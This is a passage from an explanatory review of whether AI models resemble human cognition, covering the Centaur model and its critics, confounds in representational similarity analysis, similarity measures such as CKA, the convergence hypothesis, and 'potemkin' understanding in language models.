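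Logical reasoning is the most distant of the four. Binz and colleagues left all such experiments out of Psych-101 and tested Centaur on questions based on the American law school admission test. Training on other experiments clearly helped, since Centaur beat Llama. But its score of 1.65 corresponds to a typical probability of 19% for the response people gave, and guessing evenly among the five options of a standard question on that test would give 20%. The result is evidence that some of what Centaur learned carried over, but much weaker evidence that it can predict how people reason.

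Six further experiments, including moral choices from the Moral Machine, economic games and learning categories from natural images, gave similar results. Centaur predicted people significantly better than Llama in five of them. In the sixth, a long sequence of decisions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A smaller version called Minitaur, built on an 8-billion-weight Llama, predicted people well in experiments close to its training data but less reliably in distant ones, so a model that can predict new people in familiar tasks may not do as well when the task is new.

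### Response times and brain activity

Centaur learned only from choices, so Binz and colleagues also tested it on other measurements. According to Hick's law, people take longer to respond when the choice is more uncertain. The researchers used the entropy of each model's predictions to estimate nearly four million response times. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation when it used Centaur's entropies, 75% with Llama's and 77% with those of the cognitive models. These percentages include stable differences that the statistical model fitted separately, such as some people being slower in general, so the gaps between them are more informative about Centaur than the 87% alone.

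The evidence from brain scans is more modest. One analysis used scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. The researchers used two blocks of scan data to fit a formula that predicts activity in each brain region from a model's representations, then tested it on a third block. Centaur's representations gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer they compared. Centaur's predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants responded with that hand. As Binz and colleagues acknowledge, this accuracy may just reflect Centaur's ability to predict which key people would press.

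The other analysis used scans of five people who each read 1,000 short sentences. Across all layers together, fine-tuning raised the correlation with brain activity by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013). No single layer showed a significant improvement. The researchers ran this analysis mainly to check that training on experiments had not reduced Llama's existing resemblance to human brain activity, and the results are better evidence for that than for the claim that Centaur became more brain-like.

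Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, report that other language models can come close to Centaur on the two-step task without training on human choices. They gave these models a description of the task's structure, and in some comparisons the difference from Centaur was not statistically significant. A good fit on this task therefore does not depend on having learned from Psych-101. The paper also reports that models without this training can closely match brain activity.

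### Does Centaur use the task or the participant's habits?

People's choices are often predictable from their earlier choices. If a participant choosing between two keys repeats the previous key 80% of the time, a program that always assigns that key an 80% probability would have an average log loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). The program needs no information about what the keys do. Centaur reads a participant's whole history before each prediction, so it could also use this tendency to repeat choices.

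Binz and colleagues' own analysis suggests that Centaur's lead over cognitive models in two experiments on choices between rewards depended on the sequence of a person's answers. Centaur scored well above the noise ceiling they estimated for these experiments. They explain that it picked up patterns across successive answers, which the usual ceiling leaves out. When they made Centaur predict each answer separately, it only matched the cognitive models and reached about half the ceiling.

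Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated information about the task from the record of earlier choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when it received no information about the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the researchers removed the choice history. They conclude that Centaur may have learned to predict people's choices without being sensitive to the task people were doing.

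A second challenge used misleading instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, chose the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. In one, participants decide whether to plant trees in two gardens and learn from the results which trees grow well in each. Liu and Ding altered the text in three ways:

| Condition | What Centaur received | Result |
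|---|---|---|
| No instructions | Only the record of events and choices | Better than the cognitive models on all four tasks |
| Misleading instruction | An order always to answer J, then the record | Better than the cognitive models on all four tasks |
| Choices only | Only the keys the person had pressed | Better than the cognitive models on two tasks |

The misleading instruction told Centaur to output the letter J regardless of anything else in the text, and the score measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, correct or not. Liu and Ding argue that a model that understood the instruction would have answered J every time, and that Centaur instead exploits superficial statistical patterns. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* wrongly describes the instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers.

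Their second condition is weaker evidence than it seems, because Centaur was trained to predict what a participant will do next, not to follow instructions. If a text says that a person must always press J and then records the person repeatedly pressing I, a reader who fully understood the text would still expect the person to press I again, so I is the correct prediction. The first choice in each session would be a better test, because no earlier behaviour contradicts the instruction at that point.

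The condition without instructions has a similar problem, because the record still describes the trees and the points. Liu and Ding mention this possibility and included the misleading instruction to rule it out. The choices-only condition avoids both problems. Given only the order of key presses, Centaur still beat a standard cognitive model on two of the four tasks. But the cognitive models were at a disadvantage, because Binz and colleagues gave each one a single group of settings for all participants, while Centaur could adapt to a participant's habits as it read. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person, as critics of Centaur have noted.

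On all four tasks, Centaur still predicted people's behaviour significantly better with the full, correct text than in any of the altered conditions, so information about the task made some difference. Centaur also predicts the behaviour of people who were not in its training data, so it is not simply repeating memorised sessions. Liu and Ding did not repeat the tests on new experiments. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science that the wider programme was "not refuted" but that the burden of proof had shifted.

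*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) studies smaller successors and defines the disputed claim more precisely. It divides the text a model reads into four parts: the instructions, the stimuli, the feedback and the person's past choices. The extreme version of the shortcut claim is that the other three parts add nothing to a prediction once the model has the past choices. Liu and Ding's results already count against this, because Centaur did better when it had the other three parts as well.

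A model might also rely on the layout of the text, learning where choices occur in a repeating pattern of stimulus, choice and feedback but ignoring what each statement says. Removing the instructions would not reveal this, since the pattern remains. The study therefore includes a condition that masks the content and keeps the layout. If hiding the number of points a tree earned did not change a model's predictions, the model could not have been learning about trees from the feedback. The study covers 32 sequential experiments, while Xie and Zhu covered four, as did Liu and Ding.

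Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's results but had received no response when it published its article. Their original paper addresses one of the critics' concerns by reporting simulations in which Centaur had no human choices to follow.

### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole session

In these simulations, a model makes a choice, receives the result and continues from its own earlier choices. The results can differ greatly from those of ordinary prediction. Suppose a person chooses the left-hand slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses the right-hand one 45 times. A program that predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If it plays the game itself, starting with the left-hand machine, it will choose that machine all 100 times.

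Binz and colleagues ran three simulations, and Centaur's behaviour resembled people's in each. In the horizon task, a slot-machine game that measures how people explore, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In the two-step task, it showed the same range of strategies as people. In some runs it learned only from which choices had been rewarded, in some it took account of how the task's spaceships and planets were connected, and in others it did both.

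The third simulation tested whether Centaur, like participants in the original study, would predict other people's moves better than an artificial player's. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves and 35% of the artificial player's. Live Science reports that Centaur predicts behaviour with up to 64% accuracy, a figure that seems to come from this one game.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, examined the horizon task more closely and reached a different conclusion. In that task, people have either one free choice or six. With six, they more often try the option that currently looks worse, because they will have time to use what they learn. The task is designed to measure this effect. Centaur predicted people's individual choices about as well as a cognitive model, but when it played the game, the number of remaining choices did not affect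 its behaviour the way it affects people's. The first simulation may have looked successful because a model can earn a similar average number of points to people without exploring as they do.

Namazova and colleagues found the same kind of gap in a task where the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less well when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. The reference data came from a simple learning model, not from people, so this part of the study is more direct evidence that Centaur fails to adapt than that it behaves differently from humans.

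The last task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was new to Centaur. People sort cards by colour, shape or number and work out the current rule from feedback. The rule then changes without warning. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a cognitive model designed for the task. When Centaur did the task itself, it made far more errors than people, both by keeping to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

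These results limit one proposed use of Centaur, which is to try out an experiment on simulated participants before paying real ones. If the simulation misses the effect the experiment is meant to detect, researchers could drop a good design. Centaur can still help when a record of a person's earlier choices is available, for example by estimating how predictable their next choice is.

### Human limits

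The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur on abilities whose human limits are well known. They found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond in a reaction-time test, which no person could do. O'Grady (2025) describes these tests in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, a news report for *Science* that Kritik Bakis reposted.

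The memory result arises because the digits remain in the text that Centaur reads, and a language model can refer back to any part of that text, whereas a person has to hold the digits in mind. Psych-101 includes digit span experiments, and Centaur predicted people's responses in them better than the cognitive model did. It could do this by learning how people respond to the lists in those experiments, without acquiring a memory limit that would apply to a list of 256 digits.

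The reaction-time result is harder to interpret. A language model can write "1 millisecond" as easily as any other number, so the test may show only that Centaur follows an absurd request. A person given the same request could not meet it. Both tests are far from anything in the training data, but they fairly test the claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. The results do not undermine its predictions for experiments that resemble those in Psych-101.

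### Can a predictor help to explain behaviour?

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his colleagues object more generally that even a model that behaved like a person under all these manipulations might not help psychologists understand why people behave as they do. They also argue that Centaur has not undergone severe tests, meaning checks on whether it reproduces the effects that distinguish one psychological theory from another. Namazova and colleagues' work on the horizon task is one such check.

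Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. In the meantime, they propose using it to find mistakes in theories that people can understand. In their example experiment, participants choose between two products using four experts' opinions. The experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and each either approves of a product or does not.

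The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to describe how people were choosing. It suggested that people pick the product with more approvals and follow the best expert if there is a tie. The researchers turned this rule into a formula and compared its fit with Centaur's using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra adjustable settings and is lower for better models. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so people's choices contained a pattern that the rule did not capture.

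Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a better expert liked it. In one case, the first and fourth experts approved of product A, and the second, third and fourth approved of product B. The rule predicted B, but the participant chose A.

The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two scores. The first is the number of approvals, which is 2 for A and 3 for B. The second gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A scores 1.125 and B scores 0.875. With a weight of 0.1 on the first score and 0.9 on the second, A gets 1.21 and B gets 1.09, so the model now prefers A. The revised model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and a psychologist can see from its formula that it assumes people consider both the number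 of approvals and who gave them.

The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports Bowers's view that Centaur's internal processes differ too much from people's to help explain human cognition. The product example doesn't depend on those processes, because researchers used Centaur only to identify which choices were predictable, then examined those choices and found the explanation themselves. The method would work with any accurate predictor, although one that relied on a participant's habits could lead researchers to patterns in key presses that have little to do with how people weigh experts' opinions.

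The original experiment was also small, with fewer than 100 participants. Binz and colleagues revised their model after inspecting the same choices they later used to score it. Its fit would be more convincing if it held for new people or for a version of the task with different experts.

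## How different internal processes can earn the same similarity score

Bowers objects that Centaur's internal processes differ too much from people's. The same objection can apply to models whose representations score highly for similarity to human ones, because representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between items without showing which features of the items produce those distances.

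In the earlier example with a dog, a cat, a car and a bus, a model's ranking of the six pairs had a correlation of 0.89 with a person's. Suppose the photographs show both animals on grass and both vehicles on roads. A program that responds only to the background would treat the dog and cat as identical, as well as the car and bus, and the four mixed pairs as equally different. Tied pairs get the average of their ranks, so the two close pairs each get 1.5 and the four mixed pairs each get 4.5. These ranks have a correlation of 0.83 with the person's, even though the program has no information about animals or vehicles.

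Background is a confound here because it varies together with the feature the researcher wants to study. If the cat were on a road and the bus on grass, the program would pair the dog with the bus and the cat with the car. Its correlation with the same human ranks would then be −0.62. This change in the score would come entirely from the photographs, since the program would work exactly as before.

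### Networks that rely on a single pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They began with two functions that measure the similarity of two points on a plane. One uses the distance between the points, and the other uses the angle between the lines that join them to the origin.

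The first set of points formed clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), and the second formed clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The centres are 9.9 units apart in both sets, but the angle between them is 76° in the first set and zero in the second, because (1, 1) and (8, 8) lie on the same line from the origin. The two functions gave highly correlated similarities for the first set and poorly correlated ones for the second.

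A confound can raise an RSA score only if it differs between categories and is more alike in categories that are themselves alike. Dujmović and colleagues imagine one system that encodes how objects reflect light and another that encodes their overall shape. A glossy balloon and a light bulb are similar in both respects, and a dog differs from them in both, so the two systems would arrange the three objects in much the same way.

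The researchers then trained copies of VGG-16 to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One copy learned from the ordinary photographs, and others from photographs with a single added pixel whose position depended on the category. These other copies classified the altered photographs perfectly, but their accuracy fell almost to chance when the pixel was missing, so they had learned to rely on it.

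For one of these copies, the researchers placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network represented as similar. When the photographs contained the pixels, this copy's RSA score with the ordinary network was close to the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower for copies whose pixel positions had no relation, or the opposite relation, to the ordinary network's distances.

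Dujmović and colleagues found similar results using recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain that helps to recognise objects. They added a small white patch to images from eight categories and chose its positions to match the distances between the categories in the recordings. A network that relied on the patch matched the recordings as well as an ordinary network did.

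In these experiments, the researchers positioned the confound using the target system's own distances, which would not happen by accident. In a final experiment with recordings from human IT cortex, they used only the hierarchy of image categories to position it. For example, they put the pixels for animate things closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels again matched the brain as well as a network trained on natural images, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse.

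This makes accidental matches more plausible, because many features of real images follow the same hierarchy. Dogs probably resemble cats more than airplanes in shape, colour and texture. Dujmović and colleagues call mistaken conclusions from RSA "not just possible but also probable", but they acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether such confounds explain any published result. They also compared the pixel-based networks with ordinary networks, so the experiments do not show that a pixel detector could match one brain as well as another brain does.

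The human recordings came from a set of 92 images that many other studies have used. *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data* points out that many of the animate images contain faces, which look more alike than the inanimate images do. Studies with this set often find a strong division between animate and inanimate things, but the division is less prominent in studies that control for such visual similarities.

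### Better images and controls

Critics and supporters of RSA both recommend choosing images that distinguish between possible explanations. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later paper by Dujmović's group, calls for manipulating images to remove confounds. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who helped introduce RSA, co-wrote a review that recommends controversial stimuli for this purpose, according to Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication*.

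In the animal example, a researcher could photograph all four items on both grass and road. A system that relies on background would then group the photographs by background, while one that relies on the kind of object would group the animals together regardless of background.

Removing the background altogether can cause another problem. *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* reports that plain backgrounds significantly changed the networks' representations, perhaps because such images were too unlike the training photographs. To show objects without informative scenes behind them, the researchers instead made neutral backgrounds by averaging the pixels of six different scenes.

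Statistical corrections are less reliable. A researcher who knows that background is a confound can remove the part of each ranking that background predicts and correlate what remains. In the original set of four photographs, this lowers the model's correlation with the person from 0.89 to 0.64. But background and kind of object coincide exactly in that set, so the correction also removes any credit the model deserves for distinguishing animals from vehicles. Testing the model on new photographs would not help if they also showed animals on grass.

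Dujmović and colleagues still recommend using RSA to test explicit hypotheses. For example, a researcher could calculate the distances a system would produce if it responded only to brightness, then compare them with the recorded distances. Natural photographs contain so many features that nobody can list every hypothesis worth testing, so Dujmović and colleagues also recommend using more varied images and combining RSA with other measures.

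Some philosophers hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, two systems that arrange items the same way represent them similarly by definition, whatever features they use. But the arrangement can still depend on which images a researcher chooses. The background detector and the person no longer arrange the animals and vehicles alike once the cat is on a road.

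### What similarity measures leave out

The choice of measure can also change the result. Suppose a group of neurons encodes each item as two numbers, one that separates animals from vehicles and one that separates the larger member of each kind from the smaller. One model encodes only kind, while another encodes kind and size but gives them equal weight.

| Item | Neurons | Kind-only model | Equal-weight model |
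|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Cat | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Car | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Bus | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) | (−1, 1) |

A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its simplest form, it first shifts each system's numbers so that every dimension averages zero, which is already true here. It then calculates the dot product of every pair of items in each system, including each item with itself, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists of dot products. The kind-only model scores 0.99 and the equal-weight model 0.78.

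Linear regression instead finds the weighted sums of a model's numbers that best reproduce the neurons' responses. The kind-only model can account for 90% of the variation in those responses. The equal-weight model can account for all of it, because multiplying its first number by three gives a perfect match. Regression therefore ranks the equal-weight model first, while CKA ranks the kind-only model first.

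The rankings differ because each measure treats certain differences as irrelevant. CKA scores, and RSA scores based on the distances between points, stay the same if a researcher rotates all of a model's points together or doubles all of its numbers. This is useful because the order and scale of a network's units are often arbitrary, but it means the scores cannot show whether one unit encodes size or many units each encode part of it. Regression also allows each dimension to stretch by a different amount, so it cannot show whether kind or size dominates a representation.

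CKA also gives little weight to features that vary little. The kind-only model has no information about size, but its score is less than 1% below the maximum. Size could still be essential to behaviour, for example when someone has to choose a vehicle for thirty passengers.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a similar problem in trained networks. It compares many pairs of small networks, some trained on the same two tasks and others on different ones, and concludes that RSA can mislead when some features influence the representations more than others. In a simulation for *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), shared activity unrelated to the task overwhelmed the task-related activity. The paper proposes comparing only the dimensions that matter to the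 task.

*No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) argues that regression and representational similarity analysis (RSA) differ in several ways that may influence which model a researcher chooses as the best match. A ranking of models is therefore more convincing if it holds under several measures.

Nathan Cloos and others tested what a high score requires in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024). They created artificial data and repeatedly adjusted it to raise its similarity to brain recordings. The data could reach high scores without encoding the information needed for the task the way the recordings did. This problem was especially severe with CKA. The adjustments first reproduced the dimension that varied most, much as the kind-only model does. They also found no single threshold for a good score, because the threshold depended on both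 the measure and the dataset.

### Predicting in both directions

The result of a regression can also depend on the direction of prediction. Suppose a model encodes both kind and size, but the recorded neurons encode only kind. The model's numbers can predict the neurons perfectly, but the neurons cannot predict the model's number for size. A researcher who tested only whether the model predicted the neurons would miss this difference.

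*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, tested both directions for vision models and neurons in macaque IT cortex. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and chairs, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

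Some models predicted the neurons well, accounting for about half of the variation in their responses. But these models often contained units whose activity could not be predicted from the neurons. When Muzellec and Kar compared two monkeys, predictions worked about equally well in both directions. They conclude that the asymmetry between models and monkeys reflects a real difference in their representations.

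*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar's conference abstract on the same work, reports that the units the neurons predicted best were better predictors of how accurately people and macaques distinguished objects than the units the neurons predicted worst. The difference was statistically significant, but that does not show how large it was. The result may mean that the features a model shares with monkeys' brains also account for much of its resemblance to human behaviour.

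York University quotes Sabine Muzellec as saying the models rely on internal components that "the brain does not appear to use". The recordings support a narrower conclusion, since they came from one area of the brain and other areas may encode some of the missing features. The abstract lists 288 recording sites, while a single layer of a network can have thousands of units. Muzellec and Kar found that the number of dimensions in a model's features affected the score, so some of the asymmetry may come from how many features a model has. Noisy recordings alone are unlikely to explain the result, because the recordings used to compare monkeys with each other were noisy too.

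Other researchers use differences between brains as a standard for models. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another, in both behaviour and internal representations. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) compares models with brains using the kind of mapping that relates one animal's neural responses to another's, and tests it in both directions between model and brain. A model could still meet either standard with one set of images and fail it with another.

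### Do models converge on one representation?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and others proposed that neural networks with different designs, training data and objectives develop increasingly similar representations as they grow. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If people's representations were also close to that model, large networks could come to resemble people without training on human judgements.

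*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys evidence for shared structure in representations of text, images, sound and brain activity. In one study, researchers matched image categories to words using only the similarities within each set, as in the label-free colour matching described earlier. With ten categories, they matched up to 100% of them correctly. A method designed for larger problems classified 51.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without any labelled examples, compared with 10% for guessing.

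Another study in the survey simulated a child learning words. A program started with words already matched to pictures for some concepts, then had to match two new words with two new pictures. It chose the pairing in which the new words' relations to the known words best matched the new pictures' relations to the known pictures. The program was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

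The evidence from brain recordings is less convincing. When researchers compared language models with the brain activity of people listening to stories, the better model's average correlation was only about 0.086. Another study in the survey used 92 object images and found similarities between human and macaque brains. The set whose animate images tend to look alike also has 92 images.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that a shared structure exists but reject the conclusion that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. The structure could come from the methods that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions in which people live. People take the photographs and write the text that models learn from. If photographs usually show cows on grass and captions often mention cows in fields, an image model and a language model could both associate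 cows with grass without converging on what makes something a cow.

Two systems might also form similar representations but then process them differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Their main analysis covered 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly.

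| What Usama and Chang compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before the dividing point | 0.875 |
| Layers after the dividing point | 0.274 |
| Problems that 0–4 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that 10–14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models with random weights | 0.864 |

Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode questions similarly but reason about them differently. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed, which is unexpected if similarity comes from representing reality correctly. Two larger models with 70 and 72 billion weights showed the same pattern. Mathematics was an exception, as the models were more alike on easy problems (CKA of 0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). The researchers suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have to work alike, but they say this explanation needs independent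 testing.

They also tested whether models shared information about which answers were correct. A classifier trained on one model's representations predicted whether another model would be right 66% of the time, barely above the 62.9% it would get by always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the dimensions most useful for this prediction, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed. The models therefore shared little of this information and depended little on those dimensions, although they could have stored it elsewhere too.

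The high CKA similarity between untrained models is a serious problem for using CKA as evidence of convergence. These networks had learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must have come from other sources, such as their design or the shared input. Usama and Chang's other high CKA scores could have the same causes, so those scores are harder to interpret.

The low score in later layers is only indirect evidence about reasoning. Usama and Chang recorded activity at the end of each question, before the model began its answer. At that point the last layers help choose the first piece of text, and the models have different vocabularies. Two models could therefore differ in these layers because they were about to produce different words, even if they had reached the same answer in a similar way.

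### From a model's geometry to a human process

A similarity score is evidence about human thought only when combined with a hypothesis about how distances in a model relate to what people do. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) calls this a linking hypothesis. For example, people take longer to decide that 9 is larger than 8 than that 9 is larger than 2. A researcher might predict this from the distances between numbers in a language model by assuming that people take longer to tell apart items that are closer together in the model.

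The link requires several further assumptions, which Shah and colleagues set out. The table gives a reason why each might fail.

| Assumption | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| The researcher has access to stable internal representations | Companies may not release a commercial model's weights |
| The chosen layer is the right one to compare | Another layer may arrange the same items differently |
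| The way the model divides text into pieces does not distort the comparison | A model may store one word as a single piece and another as several |
| The representation chosen for each category is suitable | The word "dog" may have a different position from the average of many individual dogs |
| The measure of distance or transformation corresponds to something psychologically meaningful | A mathematically convenient measure may not reflect how people compare items |

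A close match under one linking hypothesis may weaken or disappear under another. Shah and colleagues therefore treat alignment as a property of a model together with the assumptions used to compare it with people. They add that a match in one model shows at most that a match is possible. They recommend comparing different models, or altered versions of the same model, to learn what produces the match.

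A researcher could train one copy of a network on ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on photographs with shuffled backgrounds. Both might match people's similarity judgements when the animals are on grass and the vehicles are on roads. The researcher could then test both copies on photographs such as a cat on a road and a bus on grass. If only the copy trained on shuffled backgrounds still matches people, the other copy's first score probably depended on the background.

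## Whether similar judgements are evidence of shared understanding

If a model picks the starfish from a fox, a starfish and a cat, and goes on agreeing with people about hundreds of other animals, it is tempting to conclude that it understands what a mammal is. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The model agrees with people on the items that both judged.
2. Those items represent the whole domain, such as all animals.
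3. Shared concepts explain the agreement better than shared cues or copied text do.
4. Having those concepts amounts to understanding.

The first premise is the easiest to check, but it can hold on one test and fail on another. In Athreya and Malladi's study, Claude Opus 4.6 made the most human-like errors on silhouettes but did barely better on the THINGS triplets than always picking the same option. The other three premises involve assumptions that can't be settled by a score alone.

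### Why a test that certifies a person may not certify a model

No test can include every animal, so researchers assume that the items they chose represent the rest. Schools make the same assumption when they test a pupil's understanding of mammals with ten questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption works for people but may not work for models.

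One of their examples is the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who remembers the pattern as 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question about the pattern exposes the mistake. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a good exam question rules those out.

An interpretation of a concept is formally a function that assigns 1 to everything it counts as a valid use and 0 to everything else. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might hold, including the correct one. A keystone is a minimal set of questions for which the correct interpretation is the only one in *H* that gives all the right answers. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake façades of Potemkin villages, if it answers a whole keystone correctly but still has the wrong interpretation. By definition, that interpretation must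 lie outside *H*. For instance, a model might recite the 5-7-5 rule for haiku and then accept a poem with lines of five, six and five syllables.

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases by using definitions as keystones. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, write new examples and edit existing ones. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it answered correctly that the words did not rhyme.

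The potemkin rate is the share of questions that a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. It averaged 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1, so a rate of 0.55 means the models got about 28% of those questions wrong.

The researchers also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept. A model wrote an example or a non-example of the concept, then judged in a separate query whether the text it had written was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03. Not all language models are therefore severely inconsistent in this way.

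### Criticisms of the potemkin study

The study's main weakness is that it has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures they believe a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not measure how often people make them. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism, though it suggests that people would probably fail less often than the models.

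The post also gives overall rates of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20, half the published figures for all three tasks. According to the published table, the classification rate was doubled, which explains that difference. The table doesn't mention doubling for writing or editing, so it is unclear whether the models failed at those tasks 40% of the time or 20%.

A baseline matters most where the right answer is debatable. For the questions on psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 texts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts may disagree about which bias such a text shows, so some of the model answers counted as errors could be reasonable readings.

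Another objection is that a definition is too weak a keystone, since a student who can state the quadratic formula may not be able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications. This only modestly improved the chance that a model would get all ten further questions right. But that is a demanding standard, which someone who is right 90% of the time, with errors spread at random, would meet only 35% of the time.

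The study's automated test has a similar problem. Each model answered an exam question, then wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not endorse that answer. The researchers count such disagreements as potemkins and report an average rate of 0.62, again on a scale where guessing scores 1. Many people who know what a cousin is would also hesitate over that question, so a disagreement could be a slip rather than a misunderstanding.

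People and models can be inconsistent in similar ways. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and 46 open models failed in similar ways when changing one word in a problem about cause and effect changed the right answer. An inconsistency alone therefore does not prove that a model misunderstands in a way that people do not.

Other results support the concern about keystones. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) examines whether people and models that answer a question correctly have also mastered the knowledge it depends on. Human learners met this standard fully on 81.6% of questions, compared with 55.7% for the best model. A correct answer in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of what else a model can do than of what else a person can do.

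*KLEAR* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models apply knowledge, analyses 514 wrong answers from three Korean models. In 288 of them, the model stated a rule correctly but misjudged when it applied. This shows a gap between stating a rule and applying it, but it doesn't show that the gap is peculiar to models, because students make this kind of mistake too.

### When a high score is strong evidence

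The third premise compares explanations of the same score. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the score favours one over the other:

likelihood ratio = probability of the score if the system has the concept / probability of the score if it lacks the concept

The odds that the system has the concept after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the concept is "mammal", and the rival explanation is that the system only detects fur. All the numbers in this table are invented:

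| | Ordinary animal photographs | Dolphins, tarantulas and hairless cats |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring 90% or more with the concept | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of scoring 90% or more without it | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 45 |
| Probability of having the concept, if it was 50% before | 54% | 98% |
| Probability of having the concept, if it was 10% before | 12% | 83% |

The same high score in the first test hardly changes the probability that the model has the concept, because a fur detector would probably have reached it too. A failure on the ordinary photographs would be more informative, because it is four times as likely without the concept (0.20) as with it (0.05). It would lower a probability of 50% to 20%.

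Adding more ordinary photographs would not help much, because the tests are not independent. A fur detector that does well on one batch of furry mammals will do well on the next. Ten tests with a ratio of 1.2 would give a combined ratio of about 6 only if they were independent.

The ratio also explains why a correct definition is much better evidence of understanding when it comes from a person than from a model. To use invented numbers again, suppose that 95% of people who understand a concept can define it, and only 5% of those who don't understand it can. A correct definition then has a ratio of 19. If a model that lacks the concept has read so many definitions that it can produce a correct one 80% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.2, so copied text can make the same score much weaker evidence of understanding.

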